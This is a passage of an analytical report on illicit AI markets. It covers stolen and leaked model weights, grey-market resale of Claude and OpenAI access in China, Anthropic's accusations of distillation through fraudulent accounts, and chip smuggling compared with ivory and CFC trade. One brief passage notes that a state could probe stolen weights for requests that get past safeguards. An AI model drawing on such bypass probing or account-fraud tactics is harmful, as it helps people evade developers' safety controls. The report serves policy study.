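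There is no well-documented theft of a leading developer's finished model. The closest case from 2026 is that of Fireworks AI, which runs models for more than 10,000 corporate customers and was breached twice in October. The intruders reached "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" belonging to a limited number of accounts, according to Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026). The secrets were credentials for other systems. *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026) says the incomplete models were unfinished weights.

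The thieves seem to have wanted the credentials. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) reports that a financially motivated group carried out the attack and that Fireworks linked it to a wave of break-ins by criminals who resell access to AI models. A customer's half-trained model is worth little to anyone else, and neither report mentions an attempt to sell one.

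However, criminals have tried to sell AI developers' source code. In 2026 a group called TeamPCP offered about 450 stolen Mistral repositories for roughly $25,000. According to TechRadar's *Hackers threaten to leak Mistral files online*, they contained about five gigabytes of code for training, testing and delivering models. Mistral confirmed that the attackers had tampered with its software tools for programmers, but said its core systems and user data were unaffected. Hackread's *TeamPCP Claims Sale of Mistral AI Repositories Amid Mini Shai-Hulud Attack* reports that the seller promised the archive to a single buyer and threatened to publish it within a week if nobody bought it. Nobody had independently verified the group's claims.

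TeamPCP made a similar offer for code from GitHub, the site where many programmers store their work. It wanted at least $50,000 for about 4,000 repositories and wrote, "1 buyer and we shred the data on our end", according to The Hacker News (2026).

In both offers, the buyer would be paying for exclusivity. Someone who only wanted to read Mistral's code could have waited a week for a free copy. Suppose the code is worth $100,000 to a buyer who is the only outsider with a copy, and nothing if everyone has it. Paying $25,000 then makes sense only if the buyer thinks there is at least a one-in-four chance that the seller will really delete the other copies. The buyer cannot check whether the seller has done so, and the seller can earn more by selling the code again. The victim may have the strongest reason to pay, since it has the most to lose from publication, but that is extortion, which does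 not depend on a price gap.

### Licence breaches

Developers of open-weight models often attach conditions to them. Meta's licence for Llama, for example, forbids military use and requires very large companies to ask for separate permission. In November 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, including some at the army's main research academy, had built a military chatbot on an early Llama model. Meta said the use was unauthorised, but it had no practical way to take the model back.

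Breaching an open-weight licence is more like illegal logging than smuggling. An illegal logger sells ordinary timber but saves the cost of following the rules. Similarly, someone who breaches the licence has the same file as everyone else but ignores an obligation attached to it. The file is free whether or not the user complies, so no middleman can earn anything by supplying it.

### Why a leaked file sells for almost nothing

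Closed weights are not on general sale anywhere, so they have no legal price from which to calculate a price gap. The legal price of open weights is zero.

Making and sending another copy of a file costs almost nothing. In the formula for the competitive price of contraband, (c + t + pF) / (1 − p), the purchase and transport costs c and t are therefore close to zero, leaving only the risk of a penalty, pF / (1 − p). If a copier has a one-in-a-thousand chance (p) of a penalty worth $10,000 (F), competition brings the price down to about $10. People who give copies away for prestige or on principle bring it down to zero.

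A thief who sells stolen weights may not recover the cost of obtaining them, because each buyer can resell copies. Suppose a thief spends $2 million breaking into a developer's network, and 20 companies would each pay $500,000 for the model, or $10 million in total. The first buyer can resell the file for $400,000, the next can resell it for less, and the thief may complete only one or two sales before the price collapses. In that case, stealing the model to sell it loses money despite the demand.

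A single leak can also supply everyone who has a suitable computer. Seizing half of all smuggled servers would greatly reduce the number that arrive, but people could replace deleted copies of a file by copying any that remained. In 2023, Mistral deliberately released its first open-weight model as a torrent, and 404 Media's *$260 Million AI Company Releases Undeletable Chatbot That Gives Detailed Instructions* describes the model as undeletable.

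### Why a thief might keep the weights secret

A company that steals a rival's model to compete with it has no reason to give other competitors the same advantage. Selling even one copy would also create a witness and make the developer more likely to discover the theft.

A government has further reasons to keep a stolen model secret. It could study the model to find requests that get past the safeguards, and the developer would fix those weaknesses if it knew about them. *The AI in APT* (Sarah A, 2026), an essay on stolen weights and espionage, compares this to Enigma, the German cipher machine of the Second World War. British codebreakers learned the most from Enigma while German commanders still believed that their messages were safe.

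Defending against a determined state is difficult. In 2024 researchers at RAND, an American think tank, listed 38 ways of attacking a developer to get its weights. If a state had already stolen weights, it might not have sold or leaked them, and there might be no public evidence of the theft. The known cases therefore overrepresent people who publish what they take, and the lack of a visible market is weak evidence of how often theft happens.

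Rival developers can also benefit from a closed model without breaking in. American agencies warned in September 2026 that six Chinese AI firms had copied abilities from closed models by collecting the models' outputs on a large scale, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026).

### Free models limit the value of stolen ones

When LLaMA leaked, people who wanted a capable model on their own computers had few alternatives. Even Llama 2, released later in 2023, scored 39.9 in a SemiAnalysis comparison, against 75.7 for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. By December 2024, the open-weight DeepSeek V3 had almost caught up with OpenAI's GPT-4o, scoring 94.1 against 95.5.

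Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the remaining gap in days. For each open-weight model, he found when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on an index of AI progress. The best open-weight model on 3 December 2026 was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that score 93 days earlier. The best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind closed models.

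Other measures of the lag differ somewhat. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months between January 2026 and the time of its analysis. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 tests, found a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Developers may tune their models to public questions, in which case the shorter lag overstates how well open models perform on new tasks.

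The sooner free models catch up with a stolen model, the less it is worth to a commercial buyer. Suppose a stolen copy of the best closed model would earn a company $10 million a month more than the best free model, but the company needs a month to get it working. If free models catch up three months after the theft, the copy is worth at most $20 million. If they take ten months, it is worth at most $90 million. These figures assume that the company has no other way to use the closed model. A company that can buy access from the developer would gain much less.

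The best open model is also cheap to use through its developer's own service. Moonshot charges $2 per million input tokens (the short pieces of text that models process) and $10 per million output tokens. That is half the price of Claude Opus 5.5, according to *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026). A Chinese company that cannot buy access to an American model can therefore legally use a fairly close substitute at a low price.

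Free models are a weaker substitute for buyers with special aims. A rival developer might want to learn how a closed model was built or continue training it. A government might want to find weaknesses in the model its adversary uses. Both might especially want to target an unreleased model, because its lead over the free alternatives could be longer. Raschka notes that laboratories' private models may have reached the scores he used before their public models did.

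### The file is free, but the chips are not

Running a large model requires enough chip memory to hold its weights. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro has 3 trillion parameters, the learned numbers that make up its weights. They take up about 3,000 gigabytes at eight bits per number, or 1,500 gigabytes if compressed to four bits. The table shows how many eight-chip servers are needed just to hold them.

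| Server | Total chip memory | Servers needed at 8 bits | Servers needed at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight H100s | 640 GB | 5 | 3 |
| Eight H200s | 1,128 GB | 3 | 2 |
| Eight B300s | 2,304 GB | 2 | 1 |

A model also needs memory for the text it is working on, but two B300 servers could still run the eight-bit version for a small group of users. The servers would cost about $1.1 million in the United States and $6 million at the Shenzhen price of late November 2026. The largest LLaMA model had only 65 billion parameters, so hobbyists could run a compressed version on a powerful home computer. A leaked 2026 model could still spread everywhere as a file, but far fewer people could use it.

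Renting lowers this barrier. Two B300 servers rent for about $115 an hour at the Liquid Compute index price, and their 16 chips are far below the threshold in the American remote-access rule. Someone in China who found a willing data centre could therefore run a leaked model without smuggled hardware. But serving millions of customers takes thousands of chips, and at that scale the limits on chips and rentals matter.

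Free weights probably also increase demand for smuggled chips. The owner of a B300 server can download Kimi and sell its output without spending anything on training. Owners can earn more from their servers when good weights are easier to obtain. A leak of model weights may therefore widen the price gap for chips while leaving no gap for the weights.

### Encryption software in the 1990s

The United States has tried to keep software inside its borders before. For much of the 1990s, it required a licence to export strong encryption, which scrambles messages so that only someone with the right key can read them. Companies could generally export products with 40-bit keys, which have about a trillion possible values. Netscape therefore offered Americans a web browser with 128-bit encryption and most foreigners a 40-bit version. In 1995 a French researcher broke a 40-bit key in about eight days,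 using computers at his workplace and other institutions.

Strong encryption spread abroad despite US export controls. The American programmer Phil Zimmermann released an encryption program called PGP for free in 1991, and copies soon appeared in other countries. Prosecutors investigated him for three years and dropped the case in 1996 without bringing charges. Later, PGP's supporters printed its code in books, which they could legally export, and volunteers in Europe scanned the pages to recreate the software. In 1999, researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 other countries. The US government removed most of the restrictions in January 2000.

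Export controls on encryption did not create a lucrative black market, because anyone abroad who wanted PGP could get it for free. They did affect companies with a business to protect. Netscape obeyed them, and millions of foreign users had weak encryption because they used the encryption that came with their browser. Restrictions on model weights could similarly keep established companies from offering a model, even though determined individuals can find a copy.

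PGP resembles an open-weight model more than a closed one. Zimmermann wanted people to have it, it ran on an ordinary computer, and a foreign programmer could write an equivalent from published mathematics. Someone without a closed model's weights would need a great deal of compute to train a comparable model. The encryption case is therefore good evidence that a government cannot recall published software, but weak evidence that it cannot protect a secret file. The American control on closed weights, which formally remained in force until November 2026, did not cover published ones.

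### What happened when NBC left iTunes

Television piracy is a better test of what happens when a legal source disappears. In 2007 the American network NBC fell out with Apple over the iTunes store, which charged the same price for nearly every television episode. Apple removed NBC's older programmes on 1 December, while those of ABC, CBS and Fox stayed on sale.

Danaher, Dhanasobhon and colleagues (2010), in *Converting Pirates Without Cannibalizing Purchasers*, compared piracy in the two weeks before and after the removal. They counted daily downloads of about 5,200 episodes through Mininova, then the most popular site of its kind. They used the other three networks to estimate what would have happened to NBC's programmes if they had stayed on iTunes:

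effect of removal = change in NBC piracy − change in piracy of the other networks

Average daily downloads per NBC episode rose from 237 to 265, while the average for the other networks fell from 405 to 397. Because a few very popular episodes heavily influence these averages, Danaher and colleagues measured proportional changes for each episode. They found that the removal increased piracy of NBC's programmes by 11.4 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 3.4 to 19.4 per cent).

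Three findings support this interpretation. Piracy of NBC's programmes followed the same trend as piracy of other networks' programmes until Apple began removing NBC's from iTunes. NBC piracy showed no comparable relative increase at the same time of year in 2008. Whole seasons of some less popular NBC programmes appeared on Mininova only after those programmes had left iTunes.

The increase was about 48,000 downloads a day, nearly twice the number of NBC episodes people had been buying on iTunes. Danaher and colleagues suggest that starting to pirate takes a one-time effort, such as learning to use the software or overcoming moral doubts, and that after making it, people downloaded more than they would have bought. This would also explain why piracy fell by a smaller and statistically insignificant amount when NBC returned to iTunes in September 2008, although the start of a new television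 season makes that result harder to interpret. Sales of NBC's DVDs on Amazon did not change.

Pirated episodes were free before and after the removal, so piracy increased even though pirates could earn no more from each copy. The gap between the legal and pirate prices saved viewers money but gave smugglers no income. Withdrawing a legal product could likewise increase the use of unlicensed copies of model weights without creating a paid trade.

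The fixed cost may matter even more for AI. A company that loses access to a closed model has to obtain chips and adapt its software before it can run a leaked or open-weight one. Once it has done that, it may not go back to the closed model when legal access is restored. But a closed model cannot spread until somebody leaks or steals it, whereas viewers could already find recordings of NBC's programmes online. Most companies would also choose an open-weight model over a leaked one, because they could use it without fear of a lawsuit.

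### What a paid black market would need

People do pay for secret information that is easy to copy. Brokers buy and sell undisclosed software flaws that let the buyer break into phones and computers. In 2019, one broker, Zerodium, offered up to $2.5 million for a way to take over an Android phone. The buyers are often governments, and they keep the flaws secret because the software's maker would fix them if they were published, making them worthless to every buyer. This makes the resale problem smaller.

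A similar market in weights would require a closed model that stays well ahead of free ones long enough for the buyer to recover the price. The buyer would have to lack adequate access through the developer, and have enough chips and skilled engineers to run the model. The seller would have to prove that the file was genuine without handing over a copy first, perhaps by letting the buyer question the model. Most importantly, everyone with a copy would need a reason to keep it private. Such a market is most plausible among a few governments or rival developers buying an unreleased model, and those sales might never become public.

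This market would be more likely if developers stopped releasing capable open-weight models, because stolen models would then keep their advantage for longer. It would also be more likely if the best closed models became unavailable to more customers, who would then have fewer legal alternatives. The first condition clearly did not hold in late 2026, when companies in both China and the United States were still releasing strong open-weight models.

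A thief with enough chips could avoid the resale problem by keeping the weights and charging people to use the model. But criminals can hijack someone else's account and sell access to a model without stealing the weights or paying for chips. ReliaQuest, a security company that studies criminal forums, found that the underground AI market is mainly for access to existing models.

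## What does the trade in resold access to closed models show?

The developer of a closed model can choose its customers and cut any of them off. Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the leading American developers, refuse customers in China, but middlemen sell those customers access anyway. The middlemen charge a small fraction of the official price for Anthropic's Claude models, whereas sellers in the B300 server trade charge several times the official price.

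### Which customers the developers refuse

Anthropic's terms of service prohibit use in certain regions, including China, but Chinese firms were using Claude through subsidiaries in other countries. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (September 2025) extended the ban to any business more than 50 per cent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in an unsupported region. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority controlled by China, Russia, Iran and North Korea*, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba could be affected. For more than a year afterwards, a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia could legally rent Nvidia's best chips there but could not buy access to Claude.

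OpenAI does not let programmers in China, Russia or Iran connect directly to its models. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI warns it may suspend accounts that use or resell its service from unsupported countries. ChatGPT is also unavailable in China, though RTÉ notes that some people there reach it through a VPN, which makes them appear to be in another country.

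Opening an Anthropic account requires a phone number, an overseas credit card and a matching billing address. Since April 2026, the company has also asked some users for a government photo ID and a live selfie, according to *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* (Qian, 2026).

China requires AI services to register with the authorities and pass a security assessment, but resellers generally do neither. Qian judges that the government has little interest in stopping developers from using American models, and that small resellers escape punishment while large ones run more risk. Resellers advertise openly, including on Taobao, a big online marketplace. The trade is about as visible as the sale of smuggled chips in Shenzhen, although it breaks Chinese rules more clearly.

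### How middlemen supply access

The customer pays a reseller in yuan and sends requests to the reseller's server outside China. The server forwards them through accounts that seem to belong to permitted customers, then returns the answers. Chinese developers call such a service a "transfer station". Legitimate companies also forward requests to several developers' models, but openly and under agreements with those developers.

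Resellers get access in several ways. Some divide one subscription among many users. Others collect the free credit that developers give new customers, or misuse discounts meant for universities and businesses. Some accounts are paid for with stolen credit cards. An investigation by Matt Lenhard, summarised by Willison (2026), also found that resellers relied on free trials and stolen cards. Fireworks AI linked its October breach to this trade.

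Few people run the whole operation alone. One group obtains accounts, another runs the server, and smaller resellers buy access wholesale and sell it on. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes one network that managed more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and replaced each account that Anthropic closed.

### Prices below the official rate

In spring 2026, resellers usually charged 1 yuan for tokens that Anthropic sold for $1, according to Qian. A yuan was worth about 15 cents, so the discount was roughly 85 per cent. Qian says discounts were generally 70–90 per cent and mentions prices as low as 5 per cent of the official price. *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access* also reports prices at 10 per cent of the official price, but it takes that figure from Qian's article. Lenhard's investigation supports the claim that discounts were large.

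Zhang and colleagues found a different pattern among services that resold access to OpenAI and Google models in late 2025. They also tested which model each service seemed to supply.

| Source | Model advertised | Resold price ÷ official price | Model the answers resembled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qian | Claude | 0.10–0.30 | not tested |
| Zhang and colleagues, service A | GPT-5 | 1.00 | GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model |
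| Zhang and colleagues, service H | GPT-4o-mini | 1.09 | Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model |
| Zhang and colleagues, service A | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 7.10–7.25 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |

Zhang and colleagues chose the last three rows to illustrate different kinds of deception, so these rows do not give a typical price. They do show that some sellers charged the full official price or more. A buyer who had legal access and had compared prices would have had little reason to pay seven times what Google charged.

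The discounts on Claude are the better guide to how the resale market works, because the trade in Claude seems to be large and competitive. They resemble the first of the two kinds of price gap, in which smuggled CFCs undercut taxed gas, more than the scarcity premium on B300 servers. But CFC smugglers still charged much more than the world price, while resold Claude costs less than the official price in any country. A price gap measured from the legal price abroad would therefore be negative. Resellers make a profit because they get the access for even less.

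For example, a $200 monthly subscription can cover usage that would cost far more if paid for by the token. A reseller who charges 15 cents for each dollar's worth of tokens recovers the fee after selling tokens with an official price of $1,333. If the subscription can supply $4,000 worth in a month, the reseller collects $600. In the smuggling formula, a "seizure" here means that Anthropic closes the account before the reseller has sold anything. The break-even seizure rate is (600 − 200) / 600, so the business is profitable as long as Anthropic closes fewer than about 67 per cent of such accounts that early.

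Free credit is worth much less. Anthropic has given new customers $5 each, which would resell for 75 cents, so a reseller profits only if opening an account costs less than that. Stolen access can cost the reseller almost nothing, because the cardholder, the bank or the developer bears the loss.

A reseller only has to get more accounts to serve more customers, while a chip trader has to find another B300 and get it across a border. Competition between resellers can therefore push the price down towards their costs, even when Chinese demand for the model is strong. The developer's capacity limits supply, but for ordinary customers as well.

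At these discounts, resold access to an American model can cost less than its legal Chinese substitute. Kimi K3.1 Pro costs half the official price of Claude Opus 5.5. If resellers were still charging 15 per cent of the official price in December 2026, resold access to Opus would have cost 70 per cent less than access to Kimi.

### Do buyers get the model they pay for?

The advertised price is misleading if the reseller supplies a cheaper model. To find services to test, Zhang and colleagues searched the code published with papers from two major AI conferences in 2024. Of 92 projects that connected to a language model through an API, 21 used at least one unofficial reseller. By tracing the resellers' addresses to other projects, they identified 17 services used in 187 papers. Individuals who did not disclose a verifiable identity ran 15 of the 17, and four had closed by the time the study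 ended.

They then tested eight models on each of three popular services. They sent each of the 24 combinations a set of questions whose answers help to distinguish one model from another. In eleven combinations (46 per cent), the answers matched the wrong model. In another three, they matched the right model but were unusually far from the official service's answers.

In trials where Zhang and colleagues knew which model was answering, the method wrongly flagged an honest service 3 per cent of the time and missed a substitution 5 per cent of the time. At that rate, false alarms would explain fewer than one of the 11 failures. But a mismatch does not always mean the buyer got a worse model. One service's GPT-4o-mini resembled the larger GPT-4o, and another's GPT-5-mini resembled the full GPT-5. A reseller trying to save money would not make those substitutions, so careless routing or mistakes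 in the test may account for some of the failures.

A correct match did not guarantee quality either. All three services' versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash passed the identity test, but they answered only about 37 per cent of questions from the American medical licensing exam correctly, compared with 84 per cent for Google's own service. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the resellers may have turned off or reduced the model's step-by-step reasoning, which costs money to run.

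Price did not predict how much accuracy a buyer would lose, although with only 24 combinations the analysis could have missed a weak or moderate relationship. Buyers who pay more therefore have no assurance of getting the real model. Like buyers of refrigerants that may be mislabelled, they need a test to find out what they have bought, and websites that offer such tests for AI services have begun to appear.

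Resellers can also increase the number of tokens a customer pays for. Developers charge less when a model can reuse text it has already processed, and a reseller who keeps switching accounts loses that saving. If a customer pays 15 per cent of the official price per token but is charged for three times as many tokens, the saving is 55 per cent rather than 85. The audit did not include Claude, so it is unclear how much of the discount Qian reports would remain after allowing for substitution and wasted tokens.

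### Distillation and the value of the answers

Resellers can earn money from a model's answers as well as from access to it. Their servers handle every request and response, including long records of how a model solved a programming problem. Another developer can use these records for distillation, training one model on the outputs of another.

In the simplest form of distillation, a developer sends a stronger model many questions, saves its answers and trains its own model to give similar ones. The developer can also use the stronger model to grade the weaker model's work or to create practice tasks. AI companies routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper versions, but distilling a competitor's model without permission is disputed.

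Stealing a model's weights gives the thief a copy of the model, but distilling it does not. A developer who distils a model still needs a capable model to start from and chips to train it. Anthropic cites this need for chips in defending chip controls, arguing that a shortage limits how much distillation a company can do.

In the spring, Qian found Chinese developers who said resellers made their real profit by selling these records, but could not verify whether the practice was systematic. By September the claim had more support. ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that, according to Anthropic, Chinese laboratories had bought transcripts from resellers. A reseller that can sell each answer twice can charge the first customer less than it pays for access. That would help explain the lowest prices, though nobody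 has published what the transcripts sell for.

### Anthropic's accusations in 2026

Anthropic has made three sets of accusations.

| Date | Accused company | Exchanges with Claude | Fraudulent accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | MiniMax | over 13 million | about 24,000 for all three companies |
| February 2026 | Moonshot | over 3.4 million | |
| February 2026 | DeepSeek | over 150,000 | |
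| June 2026 | Alibaba | 28.8 million | about 25,000 |
| September 2026 | Alibaba | 151 million | not reported |

The June figures come from a letter to two American senators and cover 22 April to 5 June, according to ChinaTechNews' *Alibaba Faces Allegations of Stealing AI Capabilities from Anthropic* (2026). They average about 26 exchanges per account per day, which would not look unusual for a single programmer. Anthropic says it recognises distillation by the pattern across accounts, such as tens of thousands of variations on one prompt targeting the same narrow skill.

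Anthropic made the September accusations in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026. That period includes the campaign described in June, so adding the two Alibaba figures together could count some activity twice. In total, Anthropic accused seven Chinese laboratories, including Zhipu and Xiaomi. ClawBeat says that some paid with stolen cards and that some secretly sent their own customers' requests to Claude.

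The evidence is strongest for MiniMax. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign before the company had released the model it was training. MiniMax also redirected nearly half of its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's launch. Technical data attached to the requests in the Moonshot campaign matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. The DeepSeek campaign made up less than 1 per cent of the February total, so it is weaker evidence that DeepSeek's models depend on Claude, even if every exchange was for training.

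DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not responded publicly when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared in February. Alibaba did not reply to a request for comment from the Chinese newspaper Global Times in June. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) instead quoted Tian Feng, formerly of the Chinese AI company SenseTime. He called distillation a common industry technique and the accusations an attempt to hold back China's progress. His defence of distillation in general does not settle whether Alibaba used fake accounts.

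Only Anthropic can see its full records, and it has an interest in the outcome because it competes with the accused companies and supports export controls. It says industry partners confirmed some of its findings. But as EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out, neither Anthropic's figures nor the American agencies' September warning measures how much China's AI sector as a whole relies on distillation. A count of exchanges shows how heavily a company used Claude but gives little indication of how much its own models improved as a result.

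### Lower prices, access or anonymity

Competition keeps the price of resold access near the resellers' costs, so even buyers who would gladly pay the official rate can pay less. A low price therefore doesn't show that buyers only want to save money, and separating their motives requires other evidence.

Some of the evidence points to the ban as a cause of the trade. Lenhard found discounted resale mostly in China, although buyers everywhere would like cheaper tokens. Most of the researchers who wrote the papers in the audit worked in places such as China, where developers restrict access. Neither fact is conclusive, because Chinese researchers write a large share of all AI papers, and resellers are easier to run in China because the authorities tolerate them.

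Other evidence points to cost and convenience. All three services in the audit sold DeepSeek's models, which Chinese customers can get directly from DeepSeek. Qian describes the buyers as students, professors, hobbyists and technology workers, many of them short of money, and thinks saving money has become a motive alongside access. A student who first went to a reseller because Anthropic refused Chinese customers, for example, may stay because the reseller is 85 per cent cheaper.

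Cost is a less convincing explanation for a large AI company. If each of the 151 million exchanges attributed to Alibaba used 1,000 input tokens and 2,000 output tokens, they would have cost about $6.6 million at the December 2026 price of Claude Opus 5.5. Alibaba could have afforded several times that amount. But Anthropic would not have accepted Alibaba as a customer, and it regards unauthorised distillation as illicit whoever pays for it. The accused laboratories therefore needed hidden access more than a discount.

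Criminals have another reason to use resellers, because the developer sees the reseller's account instead of theirs. On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted cyberattacks since September. It said attackers were keeping costs low with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", according to *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026). The agency did not estimate how many attacks used resold access. Open models may matter more than resellers. An analyst at the security company CrowdStrike said even older ones like DeepSeek's were working well enough for many attackers.

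If Anthropic started selling to China at its official price, companies that need a reliable service and proper invoices would probably leave the resellers. Students who pay resellers 15% of that price would have little reason to switch, and so would hackers and laboratories that want to hide what they are doing. The regional ban gives resellers many of their customers, but even without the ban, they could use cheap subscriptions and stolen accounts to undercut the official price.

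## Which measures have shrunk illegal trade, and would they work for AI?

Governments have tried to shrink illegal trade by allowing some legal sales, encouraging substitutes, taxing and licensing the product, and catching more smugglers. Legal sales should narrow the price gap, substitutes should cut demand, and licensing and enforcement should raise smugglers' costs. A tax can backfire by widening the price gap.

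### The ivory sale of 2008

CITES banned international trade in ivory in 1989. Supporters of legal sales argued that governments could undercut poachers by selling tusks from elephants that had died naturally. In July 2008 CITES announced that China could join Japan in a one-off purchase from four southern African countries. That autumn China bought 62 tons and Japan bought 45.

Hsiang and Sekar (2016), in *Does Legalization Reduce Black Market Activity?*, tested whether the sale reduced poaching. Poachers leave carcasses behind, so researchers can observe the illegal supply of ivory more directly than that of most contraband. At monitoring sites in Africa and Asia, field staff record the proportion of illegally killed elephants (PIKE):

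PIKE = illegally killed carcasses / all carcasses found

PIKE, the proportion of elephant carcasses that were illegally killed, is more reliable than a simple count of poached elephants, because patrols that search harder find more carcasses of both kinds. Hsiang and Sekar compared PIKE at 77 sites in 38 countries from 2003 to 2013. They allowed for permanent differences between sites and for a steady trend, then looked for a sudden change in 2008. Poaching jumped by about 66 per cent, and they estimated from seizures that smuggling out of Africa rose by about 71 per cent.

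They explain the increase by adding two effects to the usual theory of legal sales:

change in illegal trade = extra demand + extra supply − displacement

Legal ivory sales are meant to displace poached ivory by drawing buyers away from it. But demand may grow if legal sales make ivory more respectable. Illegal supply may also grow because smugglers can pass off poached ivory as legal, much as Indonesian smugglers used legal rubber exports as cover.

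In *A Statement from the MIKE and ETIS Technical Advisory Group* (2016), the experts who advise CITES on its elephant data rejected Hsiang and Sekar's finding. In their analysis, poaching had been rising since 2006 and did not jump in 2008. Hsiang and Sekar gave every site equal weight, so a site with two carcasses counted as much as one with 200. The experts gave more weight to sites with more carcasses.

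*To trade or not to trade elephant ivory?* (Do, Levchenko and Ma) found the jump only at small sites. Seven large sites accounted for just over half of the illegally killed elephants in the data, and the large sites showed only the existing upward trend. At a site with three carcasses, reclassifying one can double PIKE. Reclassifying seven of the nearly 1,000 carcasses found in 2008 made the jump statistically insignificant. Raw ivory prices did not change suddenly in Africa or China either.

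Hsiang and Sekar replied in *Evidence Should Be Used in Global Management of Endangered Species* (2016) that weighting the sites correctly gave almost the same result. They had also checked other explanations and found no similar jump in Chinese sales of gold and diamonds or in the available data on poaching of rhinos, leopards and tigers. In their model, there can be an effect even if prices stay steady, because stronger demand raises prices while easier smuggling lowers them.

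This result is fragile because it depends on seven carcasses. The data are also annual, so they cannot show whether poaching rose before or after the July announcement. McAlpine (2023), in *Study finds public opinion on ivory in China shifts over two decades*, reports that Chinese public opinion did not become more favourable to ivory after the sale, which makes extra demand a less likely explanation. But none of these analyses found that the legal ivory reduced poaching, which was the purpose of selling it.

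Poaching did decline later, along with ivory prices. Daily Maverick (2024) attributes both declines to weaker demand, since a shortage of supply would have pushed prices up. China closed its legal ivory market at the end of 2017, but prices had been falling since 2014, so the closure cannot be the only cause.

### Did licensed chips displace smuggled ones?

In April 2025 the United States cut off China's legal supply of H20 chips by requiring licences for them. China had imported almost $18 billion of H20s since 2024, according to Epoch AI, with the combined computing speed of about 220,000 H100s. If those sales took place over 14 months, they averaged the equivalent of about 47,000 H100s every three months. In the three months after the cut-off, Chinese distributors reportedly sold $1 billion of smuggled chips, equivalent to about 44,000 H100s. On these figures, smuggled chips supplied almost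 as much computing speed as the H20 had, though the H20's memory makes it more useful for running models than this comparison suggests.

The ban probably encouraged smuggling, but B200 servers also first reached China in large quantities in mid-May, which gave smugglers a much better product to sell. When the US let H20 sales resume in July, demand for smuggled chips seemed to fall. China then restricted H20 imports, and Epoch AI could not tell whether the demand came back. The episode is weak evidence that legal chips can displace some smuggled ones.

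The H200 should have provided a better test, but few of the chips reached China. Washington licensed more buyers during 2026, but *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) reports that deliveries were still negligible in July. Grunewald estimates that about 40,000 had entered the mainland by November. Those chips provide 8 per cent as much compute as smugglers brought in during 2025, by Epoch AI's median estimate. That was too little to displace much smuggling, and the price of smuggled servers kept rising.

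Beijing was refusing most deliveries before Nvidia stopped shipping. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Technopolis News that China would rather build demand for its own chips (*Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit*, 2026). The stockpile in Hong Kong may be smaller than the 600,000 H200s that Reuters' sources reported. Nvidia's licensed sales of $2.4 billion in its last quarter equal fewer than 90,000 H200s at its list price for China, so a stockpile of 600,000 would require much larger sales in other quarters or a lot of chips that nobody had yet paid for.

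Licensed sales can also make smuggling harder to detect. Before December 2025, an H200 in mainland China had almost certainly arrived without a licence. *NVIDIA H200 AI Chips Slipped Past US Bans Into Chinese Military University* (Leong, 2026) describes procurement records from a university with close ties to military research. The university should not have the chips, but their presence alone no longer shows whether a smuggler or a licensed buyer supplied them.

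Careful licensing would reduce this problem, but the official in charge of export controls pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster, according to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. The New York Times reported that one approved firm had an empty office in Beijing and ties to a blacklisted company (summarised in Times of AI's *NYT* (2026)).

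### When legal sales defeat the purpose

Selling the tusks of elephants that died naturally does not require killing more elephants, but a licensed H200 can train the same models as a smuggled one. Replacing smuggled chips with identical legal ones therefore does not help limit China's compute.

Legal sales may even increase the total number of chips China gets. In Hsiang and Sekar's basic model, each legal unit displaces at most one illegal unit. Some buyers leave the black market for the legal product, but the illegal price falls as a result, which encourages others to buy there. If Washington licensed 100,000 H200s and smuggling fell by 60,000, China would have 40,000 more chips. Legal sales of a weaker chip make more sense. The H20 could meet some of the demand for running models while leaving developers short of chips for training.

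Supporters of chip sales have other aims. Jensen Huang said in April 2026 that conceding the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News. Sales to China earn money for American companies and take customers from Huawei. Officials also learn who has the chips, provided that the buyers keep them. But Beijing has refused most H200s, which suggests it will not let its companies remain dependent on Nvidia, however many chips Washington licenses.

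### How substitutes ended CFC smuggling

By the mid-1990s new American cars used HFC-134a instead of CFC-12. Smuggling continued because converting an old car was expensive. The substitute therefore reduced demand for CFC-12 only as fast as people replaced their equipment. If 8 per cent of old cars go to scrap each year, for example, 43 per cent are still on the road after ten years.

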